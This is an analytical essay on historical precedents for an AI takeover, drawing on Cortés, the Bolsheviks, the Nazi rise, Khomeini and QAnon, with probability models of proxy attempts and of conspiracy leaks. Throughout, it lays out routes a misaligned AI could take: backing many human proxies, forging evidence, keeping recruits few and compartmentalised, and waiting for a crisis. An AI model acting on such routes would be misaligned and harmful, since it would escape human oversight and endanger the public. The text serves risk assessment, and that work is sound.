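Townsend finds little evidence for the famous story that the Aztecs mistook Cortés for a returning god. Cortés never mentioned it in his letters, and the complete story first appeared in the 1560s, in a work that a Spanish priest compiled with indigenous assistants. The conquest of Mexico is therefore a poor precedent for an AI that people obey out of religious awe.

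The historian Matthew Restall also rejects the idea that Cortés was a genius. He calls Cortés "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities" (quoted in The New York Review of Books) and thinks he mainly survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. Dyck considers it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards beat such large empires, since the winning side was not small. Restall now has doubts about the term "native allies", because it was often local leaders who approached the Spaniards. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a critical review in Times Higher Education, complains that Restall attacks straw men, but that would not change how large the indigenous armies were.

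If Restall is right about Cortés, Kokotajlo's explanation that he won through superior cunning is much weaker. The case could still be worrying for AI, because it would mean that a newcomer of average talent can prevail in a sufficiently divided society. But that success would depend on the society's divisions and on luck, which greater intelligence does not supply.

Townsend gives technology more credit than Restall does. She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or died without their allies, but argues that horses, steel and ships kept those allies on their side. The Tlaxcalans could see that their villages would not survive a war with the Spaniards and that more Spaniards could arrive by sea. She thinks that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded. Kokotajlo thinks the equipment mattered less, pointing out that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for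 local cotton armour and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times.

Disease is the most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise, says European viruses were at least as important as military technology. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had succeeded without an epidemic. He also argued that even if disease cut the defenders' strength by 90%, the lesson would only change from a small force being able to defeat opponents 10,000 times its size to 1,000 times its size. A critic answered that power does not fall in proportion to population, because if nine in ten people die, the chain of command may collapse and leave nobody to organise a defence.

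For a time Kokotajlo limited his claim to periods of "chaos and disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three histories. One was by William Prescott, the nineteenth-century writer whose influence Dyck's essay is meant to undo. Kokotajlo concluded from it that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and so might have won without the disease.

That evidence is doubtful. Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma within a week of reaching the capital, but he needed the Spanish king to believe that Moctezuma had submitted, so that any later resistance would count as rebellion. Townsend places the arrest in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to capture Cortés. If she is right, Cortés was a guest for most of those months.

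Cortés then won over hundreds of Narváez's men, who became some of his most useful reinforcements. By the final siege he had at least twice as many Spaniards as he had landed with, even after his losses in the retreat. The small force of 1519 therefore had further European help in conquering Mexico.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied picking his cases to fit his argument. He doubted that three such conquests by people from one corner of Europe within about 30 years were chance, and he had predicted that a third case existed before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. But he was looking for another success, and a search for failures would have found many.

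When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. With two successes, that would be a success rate of 14% to 25%. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell, so the failed parties had less to conquer. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that the newcomers depended on finding a society with a central government they could capture and many subjects who wanted it gone.

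Narváez led one of the expeditions that failed. In 1528, eight years after losing his army to Cortés, he marched about 300 men into Florida. They met a chief named Dulchanchellin, who seemed to be an enemy of the Apalachee to the north and to be offering help against them. The two sides could communicate only by signs, and their friendship ended within days. When the Spaniards reached the Apalachee, they took a chief hostage, and his people attacked them. Hungry and ill, the Spaniards ate their horses, built boats and tried to reach Mexico by sea. Four men from the expedition reached Mexico in 1536. Narváez had horses, steel, long experience of conquest and a possible local ally, but he had no interpreter like Malintzin and found no rich state to take over.

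Other expeditions failed for different reasons. Pedro de Alvarado, a former captain of Cortés's, led an expedition to Ecuador in 1534. He lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes and found that rival Spaniards had got there first. On the Atlantic coast of North America, Spanish missionaries relied on Paquiquineo, a local convert to Catholicism. After their ships left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans. According to The New York Review of Books, the Spanish king then cancelled further exploration there.

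Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, observe that scholarship has concentrated on a few famous conquerors and the great empires. An invented example shows how this focus on winners could mislead. Suppose 40 of 50 expeditions found local allies, and eight of those 40 conquered something, while the ten without allies all failed. Anyone who studied only the eight winners would see that they all had allies and might conclude that allies bring victory, even though 80% of the expeditions with allies failed.

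A fair sample would start from a list of every expedition that set out to conquer or settle, however it ended, including those in which local rulers used the newcomers and then got rid of them. Researchers would have to define success in advance, because the same expedition can count as a success or a failure. Townsend cites Hernando de Soto's battles in Alabama as European victories against the odds, but de Soto marched through the region for years without finding the golden cities he was looking for or founding a colony. Researchers would also need to record how divided each society was before the newcomers came, and to allow for expeditions that learned from one another, as Pizarro's did from Cortés's. The analogy with AI is not based on such a survey, so these cases show that a small force can win this way but not how often it would.

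### From conquerors to AI systems

Unlike leaders who built mass followings at home, these conquerors were outsiders, as an AI would be. Their success shows that an outsider can gain power by strengthening one side in an existing quarrel, without having to make people want its rule. The Tlaxcalans and Mir Jafar were pursuing their own ends and thought they were using the newcomers. An AI could likewise offer help to rival governments, companies or factions, and each might accept for fear that a rival would do so first.

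Sotala points out that competing AI systems would have a reason to act early. The 2024 essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that human recruits could make an early strike feasible. It compares the AIs' haste with that of Cortés, who hurried to reach the Aztecs before other Europeans did. Because his attempt nearly failed, the essay treats the conquest partly as a reason to think people could defeat the first AIs that tried to take over.

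The more recent *Precedents for the Unprecedented* extends the comparison to a superintelligence, which it argues would have a far greater advantage in foresight than Cortés had. That may be so, but when the Tlaxcalans decided to join him, they had seen his men on horseback win battles and burn towns, not his foresight. An AI without a body could offer weapon designs, stolen secrets or money, but its allies would have to do the fighting and would end up holding the weapons. They might also be able to shut the system down, or ask a rival AI to check its advice.

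The conquerors also had a state behind them, or could pretend to. Cortés claimed to speak for a king who had not authorised his war, and the ships on the coast made this believable. An AI might try a similar bluff by telling people that every later system will want the same thing, so they might as well make a deal with the first one. People today would have some warning, because the possibility of an AI takeover is already publicly debated. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico when Pizarro arrived.

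Human allies of an AI would also have less protection than the Tlaxcalans, who could appeal to the Spanish king if Cortés mistreated them. Spain also had a reason to honour at least some of their privileges, because it still needed them as soldiers and settlers. An AI's allies would have no higher authority to appeal to, and the AI would have no similar reason to honour their privileges once it had robots to replace them.

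## Movements that grew from a handful of people to state power

An AI would not start with soldiers, as Cortés and Pizarro did. In that respect, a closer comparison is with some political movements that began with a few people who could only talk, write and organise. The Nazi Party had 208 members at the end of 1919, and its leader became chancellor of Germany thirteen years later. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, started as one faction of a party with a few hundred members in the capital. Lenin and Hitler were both famous persuaders, but they were also helped by organisations, money, armed men and a collapsing state.

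### The Bolsheviks to October 1917

Lenin's faction formed in 1903, when the Russian Social Democrats split. Cliff, in *The Bolshevik Party Becomes a Mass Party*, gives the two factions together only 360 members in St Petersburg that December. By the start of 1917 the Bolsheviks had about 23,000 members across Russia, according to GCSE History's *The Bolshevik Party*, a school revision guide. Then an uprising that they did not lead brought down the tsar. A weak Provisional Government went on fighting a disastrous war, while elected councils called soviets held rival authority in the cities. Over the summer, Bolshevik membership rose from 50,000 to 240,000, as Macmillan's *Trotsky and the Seizure of Power* reports. The rival Socialist Revolutionary Party still had a million members, according to History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?*

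Lenin's persuasion mattered most inside his own party. In April 1917 he returned from exile and argued that the Bolsheviks should fight for a socialist revolution instead of putting pressure on the Provisional Government. Historical Materialism's *Did the Bolsheviks Advocate Socialist Revolution in 1917?* notes that Trotskyists, Stalinists and liberals all credit him with changing the party's course. By September he was hiding in Finland and sending letters that demanded an uprising, but the party's Central Committee did not act on them. In October, after he had returned in disguise to argue his case in person, the committee voted ten to two for an uprising.

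The party already had the organisation to act on that vote, with members in the factories and the garrison, and that autumn it won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet. Leon Trotsky then gave the soviet an account of German and counter-revolutionary plots, which Macmillan calls "vivid but untruthful", and so persuaded it to set up a military committee under his leadership. The committee gave the Bolsheviks command of troops in the capital, and on the night of 6 November (24 October in the old Russian calendar) they began seizing government buildings.

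The Bolsheviks' success in October depended heavily on the government's weakness, as their failed attempt in July shows. About 20,000 armed Bolsheviks tried to take Petrograd that month but dispersed. The party's leaders and arguments were much the same in October. In between, General Lavr Kornilov moved troops towards the capital, and the Provisional Government let Bolshevik workers arm themselves against him. By October few soldiers would fight for the government, so the Bolsheviks did not need to bargain with the old elite.

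German money also helped the Bolsheviks, though historians disagree about how much. The German government wanted Russia out of the war, so it let Lenin cross Germany by train and paid for revolutionary propaganda. The Bolsheviks never persuaded most Russians. They won about a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly elections held a few weeks after they took power. They closed the assembly by force after a single sitting and then fought a civil war to stay in power.

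### The Nazi Party from 1919 to 1933

Mook (2010), in *The First Nazis, 1919*, worked out the party's early size from its membership registers. The votes in the table and the membership figures for 1928 and 1931 come from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*.

| Date | Members | Share of national vote |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1919 | 208 | – |
| End of 1920 | 2,227 | – |
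| End of 1921 | 4,084 | – |
| September 1922 | about 7,200 | – |
| November 1923 | about 55,000 | – |
| May 1928 | about 100,000 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | – | 18% |
| End of 1931 | 806,294 | – |
| July 1932 | – | 37% |
| November 1932 | – | 33% |
| March 1933 | – | 44% |

The later membership figures are uncertain. Falter (2013) calculated in *The Young Membership of the NSDAP between 1925 and 1933* that only about half a million people belonged to the party at the end of 1932, although it had issued more than a million membership numbers. According to TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?*, his later book puts membership at 900,000 on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor. By then 250,000 people had resigned. Turnover was highest among early recruits. About three-quarters of those who joined before the age of 21 between 1925 and 1927 later resigned at least once, though many soon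 rejoined.

Hitler's speeches seem to have changed the vote very little, although he is the usual example of a leader who talked his way to power. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which at least 4.5 million people attended. They compared how the vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he did not. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932, when his visits gained him some votes but he still lost. That campaign lasted six days, and Hitler flew to 21 events while President Paul von Hindenburg hardly campaigned.

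This method measures only what a visit from Hitler added to the party's other campaigning in the same area, not how far his oratory kept members loyal or what he achieved in private talks. Still, the result makes it hard to explain the party's rise by the effect of his speeches on crowds of voters.

Ordinary members did much of the persuading for the Nazi party. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) listed 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns, from choirs to rabbit breeders. People joined the party at a 27% higher rate in towns with more clubs per person than in those with fewer. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and won over many members of his clubs. Another man thought the Nazis were criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he respected was a local Nazi leader.

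A 1985 article in The New York Review of Books, drawing on research by the historian Henry Turner, reports that the Nazi Party lived mainly on contributions from members and sympathisers, while big business gave most of its political money to the party's right-wing rivals. Schoenbach, in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, stresses that most leading industrialists were speaking out against democracy by the early 1930s. Both accounts could be true, since industrialists could oppose democracy without funding the Nazis.

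None of this brought the party many votes while Germany was prosperous. Its share of the vote jumped from 2.6% to 18% after the Great Depression began. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (2021), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that Nazi support then surged in cities more exposed to the 1931 failure of Danatbank, a large bank, especially where there was already a history of antisemitism. Satyanath and colleagues found a link between clubs and recruitment only in German states with less stable governments.

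Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and by November 1932 his party was losing votes. He became chancellor because a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, and a few other conservatives persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him, confident that they could control him. Their bargain depended on his having both voters and a violent paramilitary force, the SA. It had grown so large that the German army concluded from a war game that the SA had a good chance of beating the regular army in a civil war. Once in office, Hitler used emergency powers to arrest opponents, and by July 1933 the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

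### What an AI could supply

An AI could take over much of the work that these parties' speakers, writers and clerks did. Nazi speakers adapted their promises to farmers, shopkeepers or office workers, and an AI could adapt its message to each person. It could also invent plots, as Trotsky did, and forge recordings to support them, and it could keep lists of who had paid, who was wavering and who should visit them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems already out-persuade human experts in the laboratory, but Selb and Munzert's results suggest that improving a party's best speaker might not win it many more votes.

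An AI would find it harder to supply trust between neighbours. Wissner had spent 25 years in his gymnastics clubs before he recruited anyone there. An AI that had been someone's daily companion for years might have similar influence over that person, but it could not vouch for a movement to a whole club unless the members also trusted the AI. It would need people to fight in the streets and win over a garrison. It could look for politicians who might make a deal, as Papen did, but it would have to offer them votes, money or protection.

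An AI would most likely have to wait for a state crisis. No propagandist caused the First World War or the Depression. An AI might be able to start a bank run with false rumours, but a run on one bank is far from a depression, and rival movements could exploit the crisis too. The AI would benefit most if it had already built an organisation, as the Nazis had by 1929. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opening, and that an AI could do the same. That is plausible if the AI can stay hidden and avoid being replaced for that long. The essay adds that AI itself may bring on a crisis by putting many people out of work.

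### Leaders who were not there

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini directed much of the Iranian revolution from abroad. The Shah's government expelled him in 1964, and he lived mostly in Iraq until he moved to a village near Paris in October 1978. His followers recorded his sermons on cassettes, smuggled them into Iran or played them down the telephone, and distributed copies through mosques and bazaars. By the end of 1978, millions of people were marching and strikes had cut off most of the country's oil exports. The Shah left in January 1979. Khomeini flew home on 1 February, and ten days later the army declared itself neutral.

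The tapes let Khomeini coordinate a national uprising from abroad, but he had built his authority in person. He had been famous in Iran since 1963, when his arrest set off riots, and his former students preached in mosques across the country. They told listeners whose voice was on the tape and gave them somewhere to meet. Recordings were not enough to govern with, so after his return he relied on armed committees, revolutionary courts and a new military force, the Revolutionary Guards. An AI could imitate the voice of someone like Khomeini, but it would need that person's network to pass on the forgery, and the real person could denounce it.

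The American conspiracy movement QAnon grew around someone with no public identity. In October 2017 a user later known as Q began posting on the message board 4chan and claimed to have inside knowledge of the US government. Q said that President Donald Trump was secretly at war with a ring of powerful child abusers. An early post predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested within days. She wasn't, but Q went on to publish nearly 5,000 short, cryptic messages, and readers spread their interpretations of them in videos and books.

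In a March 2021 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, 15% of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles controlled the country's government, media and financial world. Agreeing with a survey question takes little commitment, but some of Q's followers carried out violent crimes, and others joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The attack failed to keep Trump in office, and Q had already stopped posting in December 2020.

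Q had no membership list, local branches or officers to assign tasks and check that they were done. Followers were often told to "trust the plan", which in practice meant waiting. Q also depended on whoever ran the message boards, and stopped posting for about three months in 2019 when one board went offline. An AI could easily write similar anonymous posts, but to get more than scattered acts from its readers, it would need the kind of organisation that received Khomeini's tapes.

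### How long compounding recruitment takes

A movement whose members recruit others can grow very large from a tiny start. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. After *t* decades there would be 1,000 × 1.4ᵗ Christians.

| Year | Decades of growth | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1,000 |
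| 100 | 6 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 16 | 218,000 |
| 300 | 26 | 6.3 million |
| 350 | 31 | 33.9 million |

Growth of 40% a decade is about 3.4% a year, so a congregation of 100 people would gain three or four members a year, including children. After sixty years, the movement would still be about one person in 8,000 in an empire of some 60 million, but by 350 it would be more than half the population. Stark chose the rate to fit historians' estimates for the year 300, and noted that the Mormons had grown at a similar pace for a century. His calculation shows that Christianity could have grown this much without mass conversions, but not that its growth was steady.

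A movement that grows by 40% a year instead of 40% a decade gets from 1,000 people to 6.3 million in 26 years instead of 260. If it doubles every year, it gets there in under 13. Movements can grow this fast for a while. The Nazi Party grew by roughly 40% to 60% a year between May 1928, when it had about 100,000 members, and January 1933, when it had between 500,000 and 900,000. It had grown more than tenfold in 1920, a pace that would take a movement from 1,000 members to 6.3 million in less than four years, but it less than doubled in 1921.

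Resignations make these projections very sensitive to the recruitment rate. Suppose a movement recruits 60 new people for every 100 members each year and loses 20, for net growth of 40%. If recruitment falls by half, to 30, net growth drops to 10%, and reaching 6.3 million takes 92 years instead of 26. An AI could speed up the early stages by talking to many people at once instead of waiting for members to recruit their friends, but it would still have to keep the people it won over. The essay on slightly superhuman persuasion accepts that adults are hard to convert, and attributes most religious growth to births, conquest and adoption by those in power.

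### Is power an efficient market?

That 2026 essay recounts an argument between two people about whether a persuasive AI could take over a country. One of them thought there was mostly an "efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders have already taken the easy profits, so nobody can count on finding any. Similarly, if there were an easy way to take over a country, ambitious people would already have used it, and others would have learned to stop them. He added that people notice strange events and resist, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next.

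The other replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had managed it, so a superintelligent AI could too. The AI would back several human proxies and put more resources behind those who made progress. If one became a dictator, he could order the construction of the factories and other infrastructure that the AI needed to do without people. The writer expects an AI to find faster routes, but thinks history shows that this one is possible.

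German history gives each side some support, because the authorities restricted the Nazis effectively at first but later lifted the restrictions. After Hitler's failed coup in 1923, Bavaria banned his party, and from 1925 many German states forbade him to speak in public. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell, and the party did badly in elections. But Bavaria lifted its speaking ban in 1927, when Hitler no longer seemed dangerous, and in 1932 Papen's government lifted a national ban on the SA in return for Nazi support.

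The essay also argues that dictators cannot simply have been lucky, because open, calculated ambition is rare in the general population and common among dictators. This shows that trying helps, but gives little indication of how often those who try succeed. If nearly all dictators were ambitious plotters, but only one ambitious plotter in 10,000 became a dictator, picking an ambitious proxy would still be unlikely to work.

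An AI that helped a leader take power would not necessarily control him. Papen and Hindenburg thought they were using Hitler, but he soon had no need of them. The German government got a peace treaty after helping Lenin, but it could not give him orders. An AI's proxy could likewise drop the AI once he commanded an army, unless he still relied on it for something he could not get elsewhere. The AI might do better with proxies who already depend on it. The essay suggests the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect good things from systems they helped create and whose products reach nearly a billion people. But those executives also employ people who can inspect the system and switch it off.

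One commenter on the essay describes a more modest route, in which a likeable AI, perhaps not an especially clever one, attracts several talented people who would not otherwise have worked together. It gets them to trust one another through it, and they then help it on their own initiative. The AI would not have to find a future dictator, but a few capable friends would still be far from controlling a state.

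### Many attempts

Most movements fail, but the failure rate depends on which ones are counted. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. But those campaigns had already attracted at least 1,000 people, and many aimed to remove a government rather than become one. According to Ian Kershaw's biography of Hitler, the Nazi Party was one of about 70 similar nationalist groups in Germany in 1920. That implies a success rate of 1.4%, which is too high for such groups in general because it comes from a country where one of them won.

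An actor that can make many attempts is more likely to succeed at least once than an actor that can make only one. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to Sotala's alternative routes to takeover.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
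| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

An AI could back a hundred politicians at once, whereas a human politician has only one career. If each of the hundred had a 1% chance of success, it would be more likely than not that at least one would succeed. This is the strongest argument for backing many politicians, but it depends heavily on the attempts being independent.

The proxies' chances of success would not be independent if they all needed the same crisis. Suppose the crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and each proxy has a 10% chance of taking power if it does and no chance otherwise. Each proxy's overall chance is still 1%, but a hundred proxies give the AI only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because they would all fail without the crisis. Proxies in the same country would also compete for the same office. Spreading them across countries would help,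 unless a war or recession hit all those countries at once or all the proxies relied on a trick that people had learned to recognise.

Failures can also improve later attempts. After their failed coup in 1923, the Nazis turned to elections. An AI could pass on what it learned from one proxy to all the others, but its opponents would learn too, and exposing one proxy could lead them to the rest. If the AI makes one attempt at a time, and each has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of an exposure that ends the whole effort, exposure is twice as likely as success to come first. The AI's overall chance of success therefore cannot exceed one in three, however many proxies it has.

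## How size, leaks and defection limit secret networks

The Nazis and the Bolsheviks did much of their recruiting in public, and an open mass movement has little need for secrecy. A misaligned AI would have more to hide, because most people would try to stop it if they knew what it wanted. Anyone who knew part of its plan could help, but might also reveal it, by accident or on purpose. The number of people the AI could safely involve would depend on how likely each person was to reveal the plan and how long the plan took.

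### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016, PLOS ONE) is the best-known attempt to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His model assumes that members generally try to keep the secret, that each may leak it independently of the others, and that a single leak exposes everything. It leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the people who stopped an AI's attempt at social engineering in July 2026.

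If the number of members stays constant, the chance of exposure is:

L = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

- L is the probability that the secret has come out.
- *t* is the number of years since the conspiracy began.
- N is the number of people who know the secret.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year.
- exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

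The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all N people do is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes treats that chance as the average number of leaks per year and uses the Poisson distribution, a standard tool for rare, independent events, to find the chance of no leak in *t* years. Subtracting that from 1 gives L.

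Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. The third was misleading forensic science at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solved the formula for *p*.

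| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly leak chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, because it was the most favorable to the conspirators. At that rate, a conspiracy could have at most 2,521 members if its risk of exposure over five years was to stay within 5%. Over ten years, the limit falls to 1,257. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years.

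The same figures put almost no limit on small groups. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a secret shared by 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of coming out in a century. An AI with 100 accomplices would therefore have little to fear from leaks if Grimes's value of *p* is realistic.

### The correction and the critics

The original paper contained a mathematical error. For groups whose members gradually died, Grimes's graphs showed the chance that their secret had come out rising for some years and then falling, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. One reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced the faulty equations. The results for groups of constant size did not change, so the limit of about 2,500 people still follows from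 his assumptions.

A second flaw in Grimes's model affects even groups of constant size. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website, points out that the average number of leaks per year should be N × *p*. Grimes instead used the chance of at least one leak, which cannot exceed 1 however many people know the secret. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare, but not in very large groups.

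In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) converted the same leak rate from years to weeks and found that a plot among about 887,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly version of the formula gives about three years for the same group, although a sound formula would give the same answer in either unit.

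The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that the group sizes are guesses. The figure for PRISM counts all 30,000 people at the NSA, including janitors. If only 300 of them had known about the programme, *p* would be a hundred times higher and the five-year limit would fall from about 2,500 people to about 25.

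Other choices make *p* too high. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many have not. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, reasoning that the study became unethical once penicillin was available, but officials had deceived the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers *p* and raises the limit to about 3,950 people.

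Hagen also argues that one leak is not enough to expose a secret. An AT&T technician said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to its data, and two NSA employees later revealed more, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals throughout the study. Grimes's *p* is therefore the chance that someone leaks and that other people believe the leak and act on it, which may be far lower than the chance that someone talks.

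### Paid and reluctant helpers

Most of the people in Grimes's cases had careers in the organisation whose secret they kept. Someone an AI hired online or blackmailed would have much less reason to be loyal. Nobody has measured how often such people would leak, so the table uses several values, including a 1% chance per year. It also uses a simpler formula that avoids the flaw Kloptdatwel found. The chance that none of N people leaks in *t* years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power N × *t*, where *p* is each person's chance of leaking per year.

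| Yearly leak chance per person | Most people for a 5% risk over one year | Most people for a 5% risk over five years | Risk for 100 people over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | about 12,500 | about 2,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.0245% (FBI forensics) | 209 | 41 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 10 | 39% |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 99% |

A 1% yearly chance of talking is modest for someone acting out of fear or for money, yet at that rate an AI could trust only one person with its secret for five years. If the secret had to last only a month, the limit would be 61 people. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. This is especially true of an irreversible takeover, since discovering it afterwards would not help people.

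People also differ widely in how likely they are to talk, which an average hides. Suppose 99 members of a group of 100 each have a 0.01% chance of talking in a year, and one reluctant member has a 20% chance. The 99 together create a risk of about 1%, and the reluctant member raises it to about 21%. An AI that misjudged a single helper could therefore lose most of the benefit of having chosen the others well.

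A conspiracy has a reason to stay small even if its members are reliable. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a formal model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service, argues that a rational conspiracy recruits only as many people as it needs, because each extra member raises the risk of discovery without improving the chance of success. The model assumes that plotters know how many people they need. An AI attempting something nobody had done before would have to guess, and would risk failure if it recruited too few and exposure if it recruited too many.

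### The risk in recruiting

Grimes's formula applies to a group that has already been recruited, but people who refuse to join can also report what they were asked to do. If each person the AI approaches has a probability *r* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report after *k* approaches is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. If *r* is 1% and the AI approaches 100 people, that chance is about 63%. To keep it below 5% at the same reporting rate, the AI could approach at most five people.

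If one person in ten agreed, those 100 approaches would produce ten helpers. If each helper had a 1% chance of talking in the first year, the chance that at least one would talk that year would be about 10%, so recruiting them would be much riskier than keeping them for a year. Small changes in public behaviour could therefore have a large effect. If people became twice as likely to report a suspicious approach, the chance of at least one report would rise from 63% to 87%.

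The result depends heavily on what the AI asks for. Many people would report a request to sabotage a power station, but hardly anyone would report an ordinary job offer. Reports may also be less independent than the formula assumes. A single report could lead a company to search its records for similar conversations and find dozens of approaches. On the other hand, the police might ignore the first two reports.

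### Half a million people and one bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, seems at first to contradict Grimes. It had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944, but because of turnover, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. The larger number matters for secrecy because former workers remember what they learned. An AI that kept hiring and dismissing helpers would likewise increase the number of people who could talk.

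Most of the 125,310 people did not know the secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers learned only what their jobs required, while the leading scientists generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Coloured badges showed how much each person was allowed to know. If all 125,310 had known the secret for two years, Grimes's formula with his lowest *p* would give a 55% chance of exposure.

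Information about the wartime atomic bomb project still leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that security agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorized people. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

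Those 1,500 cases, spread over three years and 125,000 workers, come to about 0.4% per worker per year, roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest *p*. The comparison is crude because some leaks may have come from outside the workforce or from the same person, but it suggests that a project can stay secret despite many leaks if each reveals very little.

The agents were much less successful against the people who did the most damage. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* points out that Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Ted Hall, who spied for the Soviet Union, went unsuspected while the agents dealt with minor offenders. The project kept its secret from the American public but not from the foreign government that most wanted it. A flood of trivial reports could similarly distract investigators looking for an AI's helpers.

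A misaligned AI could divide knowledge among its human allies as the Manhattan Project did among its workers, but it could not copy the conditions that made this work. The US government could check workers' backgrounds, fence off whole towns and threaten prosecution. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the project's official history attributes its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Even workers who knew almost nothing about the bomb knew they were helping their country in a war.

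### The plot to kill Hitler

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb at Hitler's headquarters that killed four people, but Hitler survived. Stauffenberg had joined a loose network of officers, officials and civilians, some of whom had been plotting against Hitler since 1938. They had kept their secret for years in a police state, partly because they recruited mainly among friends, relatives and fellow officers. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, for example, refused to join in 1943 but did not report the officer who had asked him. An AI approaching strangers could not count on that kind of loyalty.

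The plotters ran into trouble when they looked for support outside these circles. In June 1944 two Social Democrats in the network, Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, contacted communist leaders whose group included an informer. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested both men in early July. It had not discovered the bomb plot when Stauffenberg acted two weeks later.

The coup relied on unwitting helpers. The plotters meant to seize Berlin using an official emergency plan for putting down unrest, so most of the soldiers would think they were protecting the government. Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion had begun to seal off the government district when the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. Once Remer realised that Hitler was alive, he and his men turned against the plotters and helped to crush the coup.

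The Gestapo soon uncovered more of the network. Carl Goerdeler, whom the plotters had wanted as chancellor, went into hiding, and the regime offered a reward of one million marks for his capture. A woman who recognised him at an inn reported him in August, and under interrogation he named many others. In September the Gestapo found a safe where some of the conspirators had kept files that revealed plotting from earlier years. The regime executed about 200 people.

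### The warnings about Aum Shinrikyo

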